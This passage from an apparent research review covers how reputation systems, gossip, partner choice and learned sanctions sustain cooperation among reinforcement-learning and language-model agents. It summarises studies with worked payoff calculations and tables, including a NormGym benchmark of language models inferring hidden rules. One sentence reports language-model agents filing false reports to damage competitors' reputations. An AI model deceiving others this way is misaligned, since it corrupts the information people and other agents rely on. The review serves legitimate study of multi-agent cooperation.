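| | 50% fixed agents | 30% among the learners |
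| | 50% fixed agents and introspective reward | 80% |

The fixed agents made a good mark valuable and showed which mark to reward. Learners learned to copy their strategy rather than cooperate with everyone, since cooperating with an agent marked bad gives the cooperator a bad mark. The introspective reward encouraged cooperation but did not establish which mark to reward, so some learners cooperated only with agents marked good and others only with agents marked bad. Either strategy works if everyone uses it, but a mixed population often fails to cooperate.

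In the lower half of the table, a randomly chosen agent judges each encounter and receives no reward for judging well. Learning to judge is hard while most agents defect, because the marks then carry little information about who will cooperate. With both remedies, the agents agreed on image scoring, rather than stern judging, in about three-quarters of cases.

Later studies report more success with plain Q-learners. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) reports that 500 of them learned to cooperate under stern judging and simple standing, but not under image scoring or shunning. Conditional cooperators and defectors competed at first, but once enough agents cooperated conditionally, the rest soon followed. This shift took fewer conditional cooperators under stern judging. In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement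 Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) also found that stern judging sustained cooperation among independent Q-learners. Geng and colleagues' learners started from constant defection and reached cooperation under all eight of their rules.

Chiva Gil attributes the difference to the learning algorithm and to what agents observe. For instance, updating after each experience worked better than averaging over a batch. An agent also needs to observe its own mark, as Chiva Gil's agents do along with their partner's. Otherwise, like Dasgupta and Musolesi's punishers, it cannot connect a good reputation with the better treatment it brings. Anastassacos and colleagues describe their Q-learners' states as the partners' reputations but classify the learned policies by both players' marks, so it is unclear whether the learners saw their own marks and whether this explains the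 result.

### Agents that learn to rate each other

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did without a ready-made rule. Their method, Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), places 400 agents on a square grid, where each plays with its four neighbours. Every agent trains two neural networks. One sees the agent's own reputation and its neighbours' reputations and decides whether to cooperate. The other rates the neighbours after each round. An agent's reputation P, between 0 and 1, is a running average of the ratings it receives, and it scales the reward from which the agent learns:

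learning reward = payoff × [β + (1 − β) × P]

Suppose β is 0.5 and an agent earns 1 from cooperating with a cooperator and 1.3 from defecting against one. A defector surrounded by four cooperators earns 5.2, but with a reputation of 0.1 it learns from a reward of only 2.86. A cooperator in the same position earns 4 and, with a reputation of 0.75, learns from a reward of 3.5. The agent therefore learns from a higher reward when it cooperates, although defecting earns more in the game.

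Oddly, under the formula a good reputation also increases the losses of cooperators that others exploit. Cooperators therefore need to be near one another, and in the simulations they formed clusters. Cooperation fell at first, before agents had learned to rate defectors badly, but the clusters survived and then spread.

The rating network learns from how neighbours treat the rater after adjusting to its ratings. The published reward adds up the differences between the rater's payoff from each neighbour and the average of those payoffs. That sum is always zero, so the program presumably uses the differences separately. Raters also receive a penalty for disagreeing with others about the same agent. A small penalty worked best. In the hardest dilemma tested, cooperation was lowest when agreement counted as much as the rater's own reward.

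Ren and colleagues compared LR2 with two simpler versions of it. The next table shows the share of agents that cooperated in two Prisoner's Dilemmas. T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S is the cooperator's payoff in that case.

| What agents use | T = 1.1, S = −0.1 | T = 1.3, S = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' past moves | 0% | 0% |
| Learned reputations, as information only | 95% | 0% |
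| Learned reputations that also scale rewards (LR2) | 100% | 98% |

Information about reputations was enough to support cooperation when the temptation to defect was small. In the harder game, this information made no difference until reputation also changed what agents gained from defecting. A bad rating in LR2 works like a fine that the rater can impose without losing any reward itself, so the method avoids second-order free riding by design.

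### Reputation in a learned memory

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) changed only how the agents trained and gave them no marks. At the start of each training episode, the program randomly divided the agents into groups whose members shared rewards in random proportions. Each agent saw a noisy version of these proportions and knew how noisy its version was. In the tests, the agents shared no rewards and there was no noise, so they played the original selfish game.

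In Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 4. If a share w of the agent's training reward comes from its partner's payoff, cooperating is better within the round when 4w > 2(1 − w), or w > 1/3. An agent that knew w exactly could ignore its partner's moves, but the noise leaves it unsure. Its partner may have a clearer view, and sharing within a group is usually mutual. The partner's cooperation is therefore evidence that the two share rewards, which would make cooperating worthwhile for the agent too. If the partner defects, they probably don't share rewards.

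By this reasoning, the noise should help only if the two agents have different information. Baker tested this by changing what the agents observed in training.

| Training | Behaviour in the selfish game |
|---|---|
| No shared rewards | Mutual defection |
| Both agents see the same noisy numbers | Mutual defection |
| Different numbers, equally noisy | Cooperation, often even with a constant defector |
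| Different numbers, with different amounts of noise | Cooperation, but defection against defectors |

When both agents saw the same numbers, neither could learn anything about the sharing from the other's moves, and neither learned to reciprocate. Reciprocity was also much less stable without some variety in partners, which the program provided by replacing an agent with an earlier version of itself in about 10 per cent of cases.

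To find out whether agents would keep track of how an agent treated others, Baker had three agents take turns playing in pairs while the third watched. In one test, Baker replaced one agent with a program that always cooperated or always defected. The agent under test watched the program play and played with it only in the last round. Agents trained with uncertainty usually cooperated with the cooperator and defected against the defector. Neither the selfish baseline nor agents trained with shared rewards but no uncertainty learned to do this.

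A harder test required agents to distinguish justified from unjustified defection, as stern judging does. The agent first played with a cooperative partner, then watched that partner face a constant defector, and finally played with both. To do well, it had to cooperate with the partner even if the partner had defected against the defector. Agents cooperated with the partner more often than with the defector, by up to 60 per cent in some runs, but they were far from perfect at telling the two apart. They did so only after training with many earlier versions of one another.

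The agents received random identity codes in each episode, so they could not have memorised during training which codes to trust. They had to link conduct to a code as they watched, and could store that link only in the network's memory. Baker infers this from their behaviour and did not locate the reputation in the network. In the grid worlds Harvest and Cleanup, training with randomly shared rewards led to cooperation with or without uncertainty.

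### Knowing that a partner cooperates

Baker's training gave agents both a reason to cooperate and a need to find out about their partners. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*. In active inference, a framework from neuroscience, an agent chooses actions to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. In this model, that mostly means maximising expected payoffs, with a bonus for moves that reveal more about the partner.

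Each agent keeps a large set of hypotheses about how inclined its partner is to cooperate, how strongly the partner reciprocates, how consistently it acts and how much it cares about others. After each of the partner's moves, the agent multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability of that move under the hypothesis, as in the worked example. A separate number, λ, sets how much the partner's payoff counts in the agent's choices. It ranges from 0, where the agent is selfish, to 1, where it considers only its partner. The researchers fix λ, so the agent cannot learn to care more or less.

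Pairs of identical agents played 100 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Agents | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|
| Selfish (λ = 0), no inference about the partner | 0% |
| Selfish (λ = 0), with inference | 0% |
| Caring (λ = 0.6), with inference | 95% |

Inference helped a little when an agent was already close to cooperating. Against a partner with λ = 0.7, it raised mutual cooperation from 46.9 to 52.8 per cent for agents with λ = 0.4, but only from 1.8 to 2.2 per cent for those with λ = 0.2. The less caring agents correctly learned that their partner was cooperative but kept defecting.

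Cooperating with a cooperator reduces the agent's own payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3, so it is better only if λ exceeds 0.4. Cooperating with a defector reduces the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, so λ needs to exceed only 0.2. An agent with λ = 0 should therefore defect whatever it believes about its partner, and an agent with λ = 0.6 should cooperate. Caring agents could recognise a defector but had no reason to stop cooperating with it, so they kept cooperating with selfish partners and earned about 5 points less per round than those partners did.

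Belief and motive are separate parts of the agent. The belief is a prediction of what the partner will do, and the motive determines whether the agent responds to that prediction by cooperating, retaliating or exploiting the partner.

Agents can also cooperate out of self-interest. The agents in these comparisons looked only one round ahead, which almost guaranteed that the selfish ones would defect. In another test, agents with λ = 0.3 playing against tit-for-tat cooperated in 47 per cent of rounds when they looked one round ahead and in 95 per cent when they looked two rounds ahead. Even a selfish agent should cooperate first if it looks two rounds ahead and expects tit-for-tat to cooperate now, because cooperating and then defecting earns 3 + 5 = 8, whereas defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. An agent that values later rewards may therefore cooperate because of how it expects its partner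 to respond.

### Choosing partners by their last move

When agents can choose their partners, selfish agents have another reason to cooperate, because others may avoid a known defector. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi tested this in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), using independent Q-learners whose only rewards were the game payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Before each round, every agent saw the others' last moves and chose a partner, who could not refuse.

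With random pairing, the agents learned to defect and never recovered. With partner selection, they passed through four phases:

1. For about 2,500 episodes, they mostly defected while learning whom to choose.
2. They then learned to choose agents that had just cooperated, and mostly exploited them. Cooperators still benefited from being chosen more often.
3. From about episode 5,000, more agents learned to defect against partners that had just defected. Exploitation became less rewarding, and mutual cooperation overtook it around episode 10,000.
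4. After about 15,000 episodes, most encounters ended in mutual cooperation, and tit-for-tat was the most common strategy.

In the second phase, agents could already recognise cooperators, but they used this information to choose whom to exploit. Recognition sustained cooperation only after enough agents had learned to retaliate.

The agents saw only one past move and not whom it was against, so an agent that punished a defector looked like a defector itself and was less likely to be chosen in the next round. Agents that always cooperated avoided this and earned the most, while tit-for-tat players kept the defectors in check. This is second-order free riding, and a record that distinguished justified punishment from ordinary defection would reduce it. Dasgupta and Musolesi's reputation scores, described earlier, make that distinction.

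Agents that explored too little never reached the cooperative phase. Those that explored too much passed through the phases sooner but cooperated less at the end.

### Gossip

All these agents either read the same public record or relied on what they had seen themselves. In *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026), agents also share their opinions of each other. Each agent holds an opinion between −1 and 1 of every other agent and adjusts it by fixed rules when it sees good or bad conduct. It then replaces that opinion with the average opinion among all agents within a certain distance, called the broadcast radius. Agents share opinions with no one when the radius is zero and with everyone when it is infinite. At radii in between, the agents they share with change as they move or join new groups.

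Suppose five agents are within range of one another. One has seen an outsider take the last apples and has an opinion of −0.5 of it, while the other four have seen nothing and have an opinion of 0. Gossip averages their opinions, so all five end up at −0.1, and the bad opinion has spread but weakened. In Wu and Silva's version of Harvest, though, each agent sees another in one of two colours, depending only on whether its opinion of that agent is negative. Since −0.1 is still negative, one witness can make the outsider look bad to all five.

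An agent's reputation is the population's average opinion of it, smoothed over time, and the program adds this number to the agent's reward. The agents were tested in a Prisoner's Dilemma, with 15 agents playing in groups of five that changed every round. Agents without reputations learned to defect, while those with reputations cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds, whatever the radius. The added reward can explain this cooperation without gossip. Defecting gains an agent 1 point per round in this game, but a steady cooperator's reputation can approach +1 and a steady exploiter's −1, a difference of 2 points. Wu and Silva suggest that the radius made little difference because the changing groups soon let agents observe most of the others directly.

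The radius mattered more in Harvest, where ten agents saw only their surroundings and could fire a beam that removed others for a while. Agents lost reputation for taking one of the last two apples in view, for being where no apples were left, or for firing at another agent, unless that agent's reputation was negative.

| Information sharing | Effects in Harvest |
|---|---|
| No reputations | Average harvest peaked near 67 apples per agent and fell to about 50 |
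| None (radius 0) | Harvest above 110, but sustainability varied widely between runs |
| Nearby agents (radius 5) | More sustainable and consistent, with equality and peace preserved |
| Everyone | Largest and most sustainable harvest and most accurate punishment, but less equality |

Wu and Silva measured the accuracy of punishment as the share of hits that landed on agents with negative reputations. Sharing reputations with everyone may have reduced equality because an agent with a bad reputation could expect punishment wherever it went and had little chance to recover. Even at radius 0, the reputation in an agent's reward averaged everyone's opinions. The comparison therefore shows the effect of agents knowing more about one another, but includes no population with fully private reputations.

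Wu and Silva's agents always report their opinions truthfully. An agent that could lie might gain by damaging its competitors' reputations, as some of Ye and Steinhardt's language-model agents did when they filed false reports. Averaging opinions offers little protection in Harvest, where one false opinion could make an agent with a neutral reputation a target for everyone within range.

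## How a group learns what to punish

Wu and Silva's agents punish others for having a bad reputation, but the program defines which conduct leads to one. In most of the other models, the modeller also decides what counts as an offence. Learning agents can instead settle this among themselves. The result is a shared convention, and different groups may come to punish different conduct.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) takes its general definition of a convention from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who defines conventional behaviour as behaviour that people repeat because of the weight of precedent. Suppose a driver keeps to the left and remembers everyone else doing so. The driver is following a convention if replacing those memories with memories of people keeping right would make the driver keep right.

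### Why more than one convention can be stable

Some conventions need no punishment. In *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, Puelma Touzel (2026) explains this with two cars approaching a crossing. The table gives one driver's payoffs in a common version of this game, which theorists call chicken.

| | Other driver stops | Other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | 1 |
| Go | 3.5 | 0 |

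Each driver does best by going if the other stops and by stopping if the other goes. There are traffic lights, and each driver sees only its own. A third of the time both lights are red, and otherwise one is red and the other green. A driver that sees green knows the other sees red. If the other stops at red, going earns 3.5 and stopping earns 3. A driver that sees red knows there is an even chance that the other sees red too, so it earns an average of 2 by stopping and 1.75 by going. Neither driver can gain by ignoring its light while the other obeys.

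In a correlated equilibrium like this one, a shared source gives each agent a suggestion, and no agent can do better by ignoring its suggestion as long as the others follow theirs. The drivers earn 2.5 on average. Without lights, they could each stop at random two-thirds of the time, which is a Nash equilibrium, but they would earn only 2.33 on average.

Either colour can come to mean "stop". If both lights are red only one time in ten, "stop at red" and "stop at green" are both stable conventions. When everyone stops at green, drivers crash whenever both lights are red, so they earn about 2.0 on average instead of 2.3, but a driver that switched alone would earn even less. Puelma Touzel used the replicator equation to test which convention would spread. Almost every starting population came to stop at red when both lights were often red, but a substantial share came to stop at green when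 this was rarer.

No signal can have this effect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting earns more whatever the partner does. Punishment can change that. It can also support opposite conventions among the same agents. Suppose agents plant red or green berries, each gains 1 by planting its favourite colour, and a punished agent loses 3. One other agent sees each planting. A share x of agents punish planting green, and the rest punish planting red. By the condition (q − u)f > g, an agent that prefers green will plant red if

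(x − (1 − x)) × 3 > 1

which means x > 2/3. By the same reasoning, everyone plants green if x < 1/3. In between, each agent plants its favourite.

This calculation doesn't explain why an agent would punish the colour that the others punish. If agents have no reason to do so, x has no tendency to move towards 0 or 1.

### The Classifier Norm Model

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) describe the Classifier Norm Model in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. The reinforcement learning agents in this model are not told which conduct is wrong. Each has a neural network, the classifier, that predicts what the group would punish, and the agent earns extra reward for punishing in line with that prediction.

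The classifier learns from a public record. An agent has an opportunity to punish whenever its beam is ready and another agent is in range. For each opportunity, the program records who could have fired at whom, what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and not firing as approval. Every agent receives the whole record, but agents don't share their rewards or policies. The record doesn't distinguish hits that enforce a norm from hits that only remove a competitor.

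The classifier uses the image that the potential punisher saw to estimate the probability p of a hit. Its error, or loss, is −log p if the agent fired and −log(1 − p) if it did not. An estimate of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 if the agent fired and 1.61 if it did not. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.

Hits are rare, so the program gives them extra weight. It draws 32 opportunities that led to a hit and 1,024 that did not, averages the loss within each set, and weights the two averages equally. The estimate therefore shows whether a target of this kind gets hit more often than the average target, rather than how often agents get hit.

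Suppose half of all opportunities to punish involve a grey agent and half a red one, and agents fire at 6 per cent of the grey ones and 2 per cent of the red ones. The estimates that minimise the loss are about 0.61 for grey and 0.33 for red. The threshold is 0.5, so the model classes grey agents as punishable, even though others leave them alone 94 per cent of the time.

The next table shows the extra reward.

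| | Estimate of 0.5 or more | Estimate below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fires | +α | −β |
| Agent holds fire | 0 | 0 |

Vinitsky and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 0.4 in one game, and to 1 and 2 in the other. For comparison, a piece of fruit is worth 1 or 2 points. In the example, agents would learn to fire more at grey agents and less at red ones. The new record would show a larger difference between the colours, and the classifiers would become more certain. The researchers call this a bandwagon effect, and it can turn a slight, accidental tendency into a convention.

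The agents learn to punish, avoid punishment and collect fruit at the same time. After a fixed number of steps, the researchers stop training the classifier, so each agent keeps the same model of what the group punishes while its behaviour can still change.

### Two games with a choice of convention

In each of the model's test games, agents have to do some work for the group that each would rather leave to others, and they also have to agree on which work to do.

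In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share an orchard with 384 berry spots, and any agent can replant a spot in red, green or blue. At each step, a spot's probability of growing a berry is 0.0000025 times the number of berries of its colour in the orchard. An agent earns 2 points from a berry of its preferred colour, which is red for half the agents and green for the other half, and 1 point from any other berry. The next table applies this growth rule to three orchards, counting every spot as a berry.

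| Orchard | Berries per step | Points per step for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Split evenly among the colours | 0.12 | At most 0.20 |
| All blue | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All red or all green | 0.37 | 0.55 if everyone eats equally |

Growing only one colour triples the harvest, but the agents disagree about which colour to grow, and planting takes time they could spend eating.

The other game, Clean Up with a start-up problem, has two kinds of pollution. Apples grow faster the more one kind outweighs the other, so agents that clean both equally achieve nothing. (The growth formula in the paper's appendix would make apples grow at practically the same rate whatever the agents cleaned, so it presumably contains a misprint.)

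In both games, an agent takes on the colour of its latest planting or cleaning and turns grey after eating without working, so one image is enough to tell what it has been doing. Under an earlier version of this rule in Allelopathic Harvest, workers began to look like free riders once most berries were the same colour, because they had little left to replant. They learned to keep recolouring berries just to avoid turning grey. The researchers then changed the rule so that agents turn grey less often as one colour becomes dominant.

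A first hit from the beam freezes an agent for 25 steps and marks it. The mark fades if nobody hits the agent again within 50 steps. A second hit before then removes the agent for 25 steps and takes 10 points from it. An agent loses no points for firing, but it can't move in the same step. As in Gathering, a hit also keeps a competitor from acting for a while, so agents have a selfish reason to fire at anyone near the fruit.

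### The same amount of punishment, aimed differently

Vinitsky and colleagues trained 20 groups in Allelopathic Harvest and 10 in the clean-up game, and compared them with groups of the same learners without the extra reward. Not counting that reward, groups using the Classifier Norm Model earned more on average in both games, even after losing time and points to punishment. The paper presents these gains only as learning curves, which vary widely between groups. In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour made up more than half of the berries on average, and in the clean-up game the groups concentrated on one kind of pollution.

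These groups earned more without punishing less. The number of hits stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in the clean-up game. One possible reason for the rise is that α was 1 there, so a hit in line with the classifier earned an agent as much reward as an apple.

The difference was in who got hit. Suppose a group has ten free riders and ten workers, and its members hit one another 100 times in an episode. If they fire at whoever is closest to the fruit, each agent might receive five hits, and a free rider would not be hit less if it started working. If 80 of the same 100 hits land on free riders and 20 on workers, each free rider receives eight and each worker two, so working saves an agent six hits.

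In Allelopathic Harvest, the researchers measured how much more likely an agent was to be punished for free riding, or for planting the second most common colour, than for planting the most common one. The Classifier Norm Model made both behaviours riskier. Punishing free riding teaches agents to work, and punishing the less common colour teaches them to plant the same colour as everyone else.

### Groups that settled on blue

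No agent in Allelopathic Harvest prefers blue berries, but some groups ended up with mostly blue orchards. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early in training and fire at free riders, the classifiers learn to label blue agents as approved, and the bandwagon effect then leads the group to plant mostly blue. Every agent would earn at least as much per berry in a red or a green orchard, and half of them would earn twice as much.

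An agent that tries to leave the blue convention on its own risks punishment, but it would gain very little even if nobody fired at it. With 380 blue berries and 4 red ones, each red spot grows fruit 95 times more slowly than each blue one. In the table of harvests, an all-blue orchard yields almost twice as many points as an evenly split one, which is why groups with the blue convention could still do better than groups without any convention.

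What agents planted changed mostly in the first 100 million steps. After that, a few groups shifted slightly and one fell back to complete free riding. Some mostly blue orchards also drifted a little, perhaps because no agent prefers blue. Vinitsky and colleagues cannot fully explain how groups choose one convention over another, and they accept that in some games the model might produce only harmful or unfair conventions.

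### Changing one part at a time

The researchers tested three changes to the model in the clean-up game, with ten groups for each.

| Change | Effect on the group's return |
|---|---|
| The classifier never stops learning | Rises sharply, then falls quickly |
| Agents learn only from the punishments they witness | Better than without the model, but below the full version |
| α and β are both 0.9 | Slightly lower than with 1 and 2, but still better than without the model |

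The first result shows that the convention does not maintain itself. Vinitsky and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Once free riding has become rare, the few remaining random hits land mostly on workers, so the classifier may start to treat workers as offenders. Alternatively, the classifier may lose its ability to classify free riders once it no longer receives examples of them, a known weakness of neural networks.

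The way the classifier weights its examples makes the first explanation more plausible. When nearly everyone works and hits are random, the targets that agents hit look like the ones they spare. The best estimate for a worker is then 0.5, which is also the threshold, so a small chance fluctuation could make workers punishable. Freezing the classifier prevents this, but it also means that the researchers imposed some of the stability seen later in training.

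The second result shows that a public record helps but is not essential. An agent that relies on what it witnesses has far fewer examples to learn from, but it can still learn enough to improve the group's return. This matters where nobody keeps a central record.

When the reward and penalty are equal, the penalty for a hit that goes against the classifier falls below the value of an apple, so an agent can gain by hitting an approved worker if this gets it one more apple. The model still helped, so its benefit doesn't depend on a penalty twice as large as the reward. The researchers did not test the reward and the penalty separately, so it is unclear whether agents mainly needed a reason to punish offenders or a reason to leave others alone.

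### Do people punish because others do?

The extra reward removes second-order free riding by design, because an agent that fires at an approved target gains α at once, whether or not the group benefits. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore show what happens when agents are rewarded for punishing with their group, but not how agents could come to have such a reward. They justify the assumption by citing people as an example.

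Evolutionary theorists have tried to explain such a motive. In a model by Henrich and Boyd (2001), a tendency to copy the majority can keep costly punishment stable.

*Conditional punishment* (Li, Molleman and van Dolder, 2020) tested whether people punish more when others punish more. In the study, 999 people in the United States played a single Prisoner's Dilemma online. Each player earned 18 points if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 25 and the cooperator earned 9. Players could then spend up to 10 points on punishing their partner, but only if the partner had defected. Each point spent took 3 from the partner.

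Before learning what their partner had done, players stated how much they would punish a defection in each of several situations. For 501 players, the situations differed in how severely an earlier group had punished defectors. For the other 498, the situations differed in how many of the earlier group had cooperated. The earlier group had no influence on anyone's payoff, so players had no material reason to take it into account.

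| Type of punisher | Points spent at the lowest level in the earlier group | Points spent at the highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Conformist: punishes more when others punished more | 0.8 | 6.5 |
| Norm enforcer: punishes more when others cooperated more | 1.6 | 6.3 |

Many conformists exactly matched the average punishment in the earlier group. Other players punished by the same amount in every situation. Among these players, the most common choice by cooperators was 8 points, which leaves a cooperator and the partner who exploited them with 1 point each. These players may have wanted to equalize earnings.

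The experiment only partly supports the assumption of Vinitsky and colleagues. Some people do adjust their punishment to what others do, even with nothing to gain. But 45 per cent of the players who could respond to others' punishment never punished, whereas every agent in the Classifier Norm Model has a motive to match its punishment to that of others. The players also knew that the offence was defection and matched how severely others punished it, while the agents have to learn which conduct gets punished. Answering the same question for a range of situations may also have encouraged some people to vary their answers.

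Li, Molleman and van Dolder then simulated populations of 100 agents with fixed punishment strategies. In each round, agents form their beliefs about the population from a sample of ten others. They cooperate if they believe that more than half of the population punishes. Conformists punish under the same condition, while norm enforcers punish if they believe that more than half of the population cooperates. In every population, 30 per cent of the agents always punish defectors.

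| Added to the 30 per cent | Starting from little cooperation | Starting from high cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Cooperation never develops | Cooperation is lost |
| Norm enforcers | It can take very long to develop | It lasts |
| Conformists | It develops readily but can collapse | It can collapse and recover |
| Both | It develops quickly and lasts | It lasts |

Conformists can start cooperation because small samples are often misleading. If 30 per cent of the population punishes, about one sample in 20 contains more than five punishers. A conformist that draws such a sample punishes in the next round, which makes it more likely that others will see enough punishers to join in. A misleading sample can also lead conformists to stop punishing. Norm enforcers are steadier because they respond to the level of cooperation, which remains high even if some agents stop punishing for a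 while.

The researchers also derived which outcome prevails in the long run when agents see the whole population and rarely make mistakes. Cooperation prevails if the share of unconditional punishers plus half the combined share of the two conditional types, conformists and norm enforcers, exceeds one-half. If 30 per cent of the population are unconditional punishers, more than 40 per cent must be conformists or norm enforcers.

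These agents are much simpler than the reinforcement learners, but they have a similar weakness. Cooperation was unstable when it depended on conformists who kept updating their beliefs about others, and it collapsed when Vinitsky and colleagues let their classifiers keep learning. Neither model tests whether agents would keep punishing if they could save reward by stopping, because the simulated agents have fixed strategies and the learners receive α.

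### Sanctions as information to onlookers

In standard reinforcement learning, a punishment is a loss of reward, and only the punished agent learns from it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues think this misses much of what sanctions do among people. They define a sanction as any information from other people that makes an action less likely (or, for approval, more likely). A sanction can influence anyone who sees it or hears about it. If someone remarks to a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister loses nothing, but the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave and may vote differently.

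Their theory models people as something like language models that have absorbed a culture and act by predicting what a person like them would do in the situation. A remembered sanction changes that prediction. The theory needs no numerical reward, and even whether a gesture expresses approval or disapproval is a convention that people have to learn. From this theory, the researchers conjecture that groups will keep their established conventions and that newcomers will learn them by watching others get sanctioned.

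The Classifier Norm Model lies between these two views. A hit reduces the target's reward and gives every onlooker an example, which onlookers use only to learn whom to punish. The classifier classifies the other agents in view and does not penalize an agent for its own conduct. An agent that has watched others get hit for free riding therefore still has to be hit itself before it learns to work, whereas people can often learn this by watching.

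Explaining behaviour without rewards also has drawbacks. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues maintain that their theory can account for everything that incentives explain, and more simply. But a theory that can redescribe any effect of incentives as a prediction is hard to test against one that relies on incentives. Their theory also starts with agents that already have a culture, so, as they acknowledge, it explains less about how culture began. Vinitsky and colleagues' learners start with no conventions and develop them.

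Agents can learn conventions without sanctions. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents infer rules by watching how experienced agents behave. They learn existing rules quickly, pass them on as the population changes, and settle on shared rules in groups that start with none. Sanctions would still matter for agents with no motive of their own to comply, because they might obey only if they expect punishment.

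Visible sanctions can also reveal which authority a group takes seriously. *Normative Modules* (2024) gives language-model agents a component that compares an institution's judgement of an action with whether the community would criticise that action. The component weights each institution by how well its judgements predict the community's reactions. When the only institution present had no real authority, an agent with this component learned to disregard that institution as the number of other agents grew.

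### Inferring a hidden rule from visible sanctions

A newcomer could learn a great deal by watching sanctions, but current language models make poor use of them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, placed a newcomer in a small grid world, such as a café or a clothing shop, with several other agents that follow a script. The group has one hidden rule, which the researchers chose from 50 arbitrary ones in four families:

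- **Access:** where an agent may go, such as which door it may leave by.
- **Procedure:** how or when it may move, such as only on certain turns.
- **Coordination:** how it must act relative to others, such as queuing in a zigzag.
- **Allocation:** who may use what, such as which group may take which seats.

Any agent can break the rule and still reach its goals. When an agent does, a red cross visible to everyone appears on it for one step. The newcomer also loses points for its own violations. It has 200 steps to work out the rule. A language model writes down its current belief about the rule after each step, then has to rely on its final belief in a series of tests. It passes a test only if it reaches both of its goals without breaking the rule, and the shortest route always breaks it.

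The next table gives the percentage of tests passed in the layout where the newcomer had learned.

| Newcomer | All rules | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 36.1 | 0 | 37.5 | 15.2 |
| Best person observed for each rule | 88.0 | 100 | 100 | 88.0 | 67.0 |
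| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7 | 100 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 |

The last row shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could nearly always obey a rule it knew, so its main difficulty was working the rule out. The models also did nearly as well in new layouts, which suggests they had learned more than which squares to avoid.

For the human figure, Li, Zhang and colleagues report the best performance on each rule, not the average. Fifty people each tried two of 25 rules, so each rule had about four attempts. If every attempt had an independent 41 per cent chance of success, at least one of four would succeed about 88 per cent of the time. The figure confirms, as the researchers intended, that people can solve the task, but it doesn't show that a typical person does better than Claude Opus 5.

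Learning from lost reward alone worked badly. The researchers trained a new deep Q-learner for each rule over a million steps. The better of two designs passed 12.7 per cent of the tests in the familiar layout and 2 per cent in new ones. One of the designs always reached its goals when there were no penalties for violations or collisions, but mostly failed to reach them when there were.

The language models learned mainly from their own mistakes. Another language model judged how closely their stated beliefs matched the true rule. Beliefs improved most after a model's own violation, less after it saw someone else's, and hardly at all after it saw others act without being sanctioned. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed it had to stay at least a certain distance from members of other social groups. It saw other agents come closer 173 times without being sanctioned, but dropped this belief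 only after incurring a penalty itself. The people in the study said they had relied either mostly on watching others or equally on that and their own experience.

This failure is striking because NormGym gives onlookers unusually reliable evidence. Every violation brings an immediate sanction, so onlookers can infer that any unsanctioned move is allowed, which they could not do in most groups. The benchmark is also easier than real groups because the rule never changes and no agent has to decide whether to enforce it.

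Li, Zhang and colleagues also tried to teach the skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on some rules and tested it on others from the same family. Training it both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions worked best, raising its success rate from 0 to 13.7 per cent (7 of 51 tests). When trained on either task alone, it succeeded in 2 per cent of tests or fewer. Even after training, the model hardly ever revised its beliefs in response to what other agents did.

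## How enforced rules, even arbitrary ones, change what agents learn

An enforced rule can protect agents from a harm they have not learned to recognise. Many cultures that depend on maize soak it in an alkaline solution, often without knowing that this prevents illness. Someone who skipped the soaking would fall ill only much later, but others might criticise them the same day.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (January 2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave reinforcement learners a problem of this kind and added a silly rule to see whether it would help. The journal article is the final version of their January 2020 preprint, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*.

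### A world with one poisonous berry

Twelve agents learn independently, each with its own neural network. The program picks eight of them at random for each episode of 1,000 steps. They move around a grid and eat berries, which come in 24 colours and are worth 4 points each. Berries grow back so quickly that the agents hardly compete for them.

Pink berries are poisonous. They also give 4 points, but starting 100 steps after an agent eats one, every further berry it eats gives only 1 point. No agent can see who is poisoned.

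The researchers trained separate groups under three conditions:

- **No rules:** no berry is taboo.
- **Important rule:** the poisonous berry is taboo.
- **Silly rule:** the poisonous berry and one harmless berry are both taboo.

An agent that eats a taboo berry changes colour in the other agents' view, but it can't see this mark itself. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) explain in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* that if the mark were visible to the agent, it could tell immediately which berry had caused it.

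Any agent can fire a punishing beam at another. The shooter loses 20 points for a hit, but gets 35 back if the target is marked. The hit also removes the mark.

| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Effect on the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
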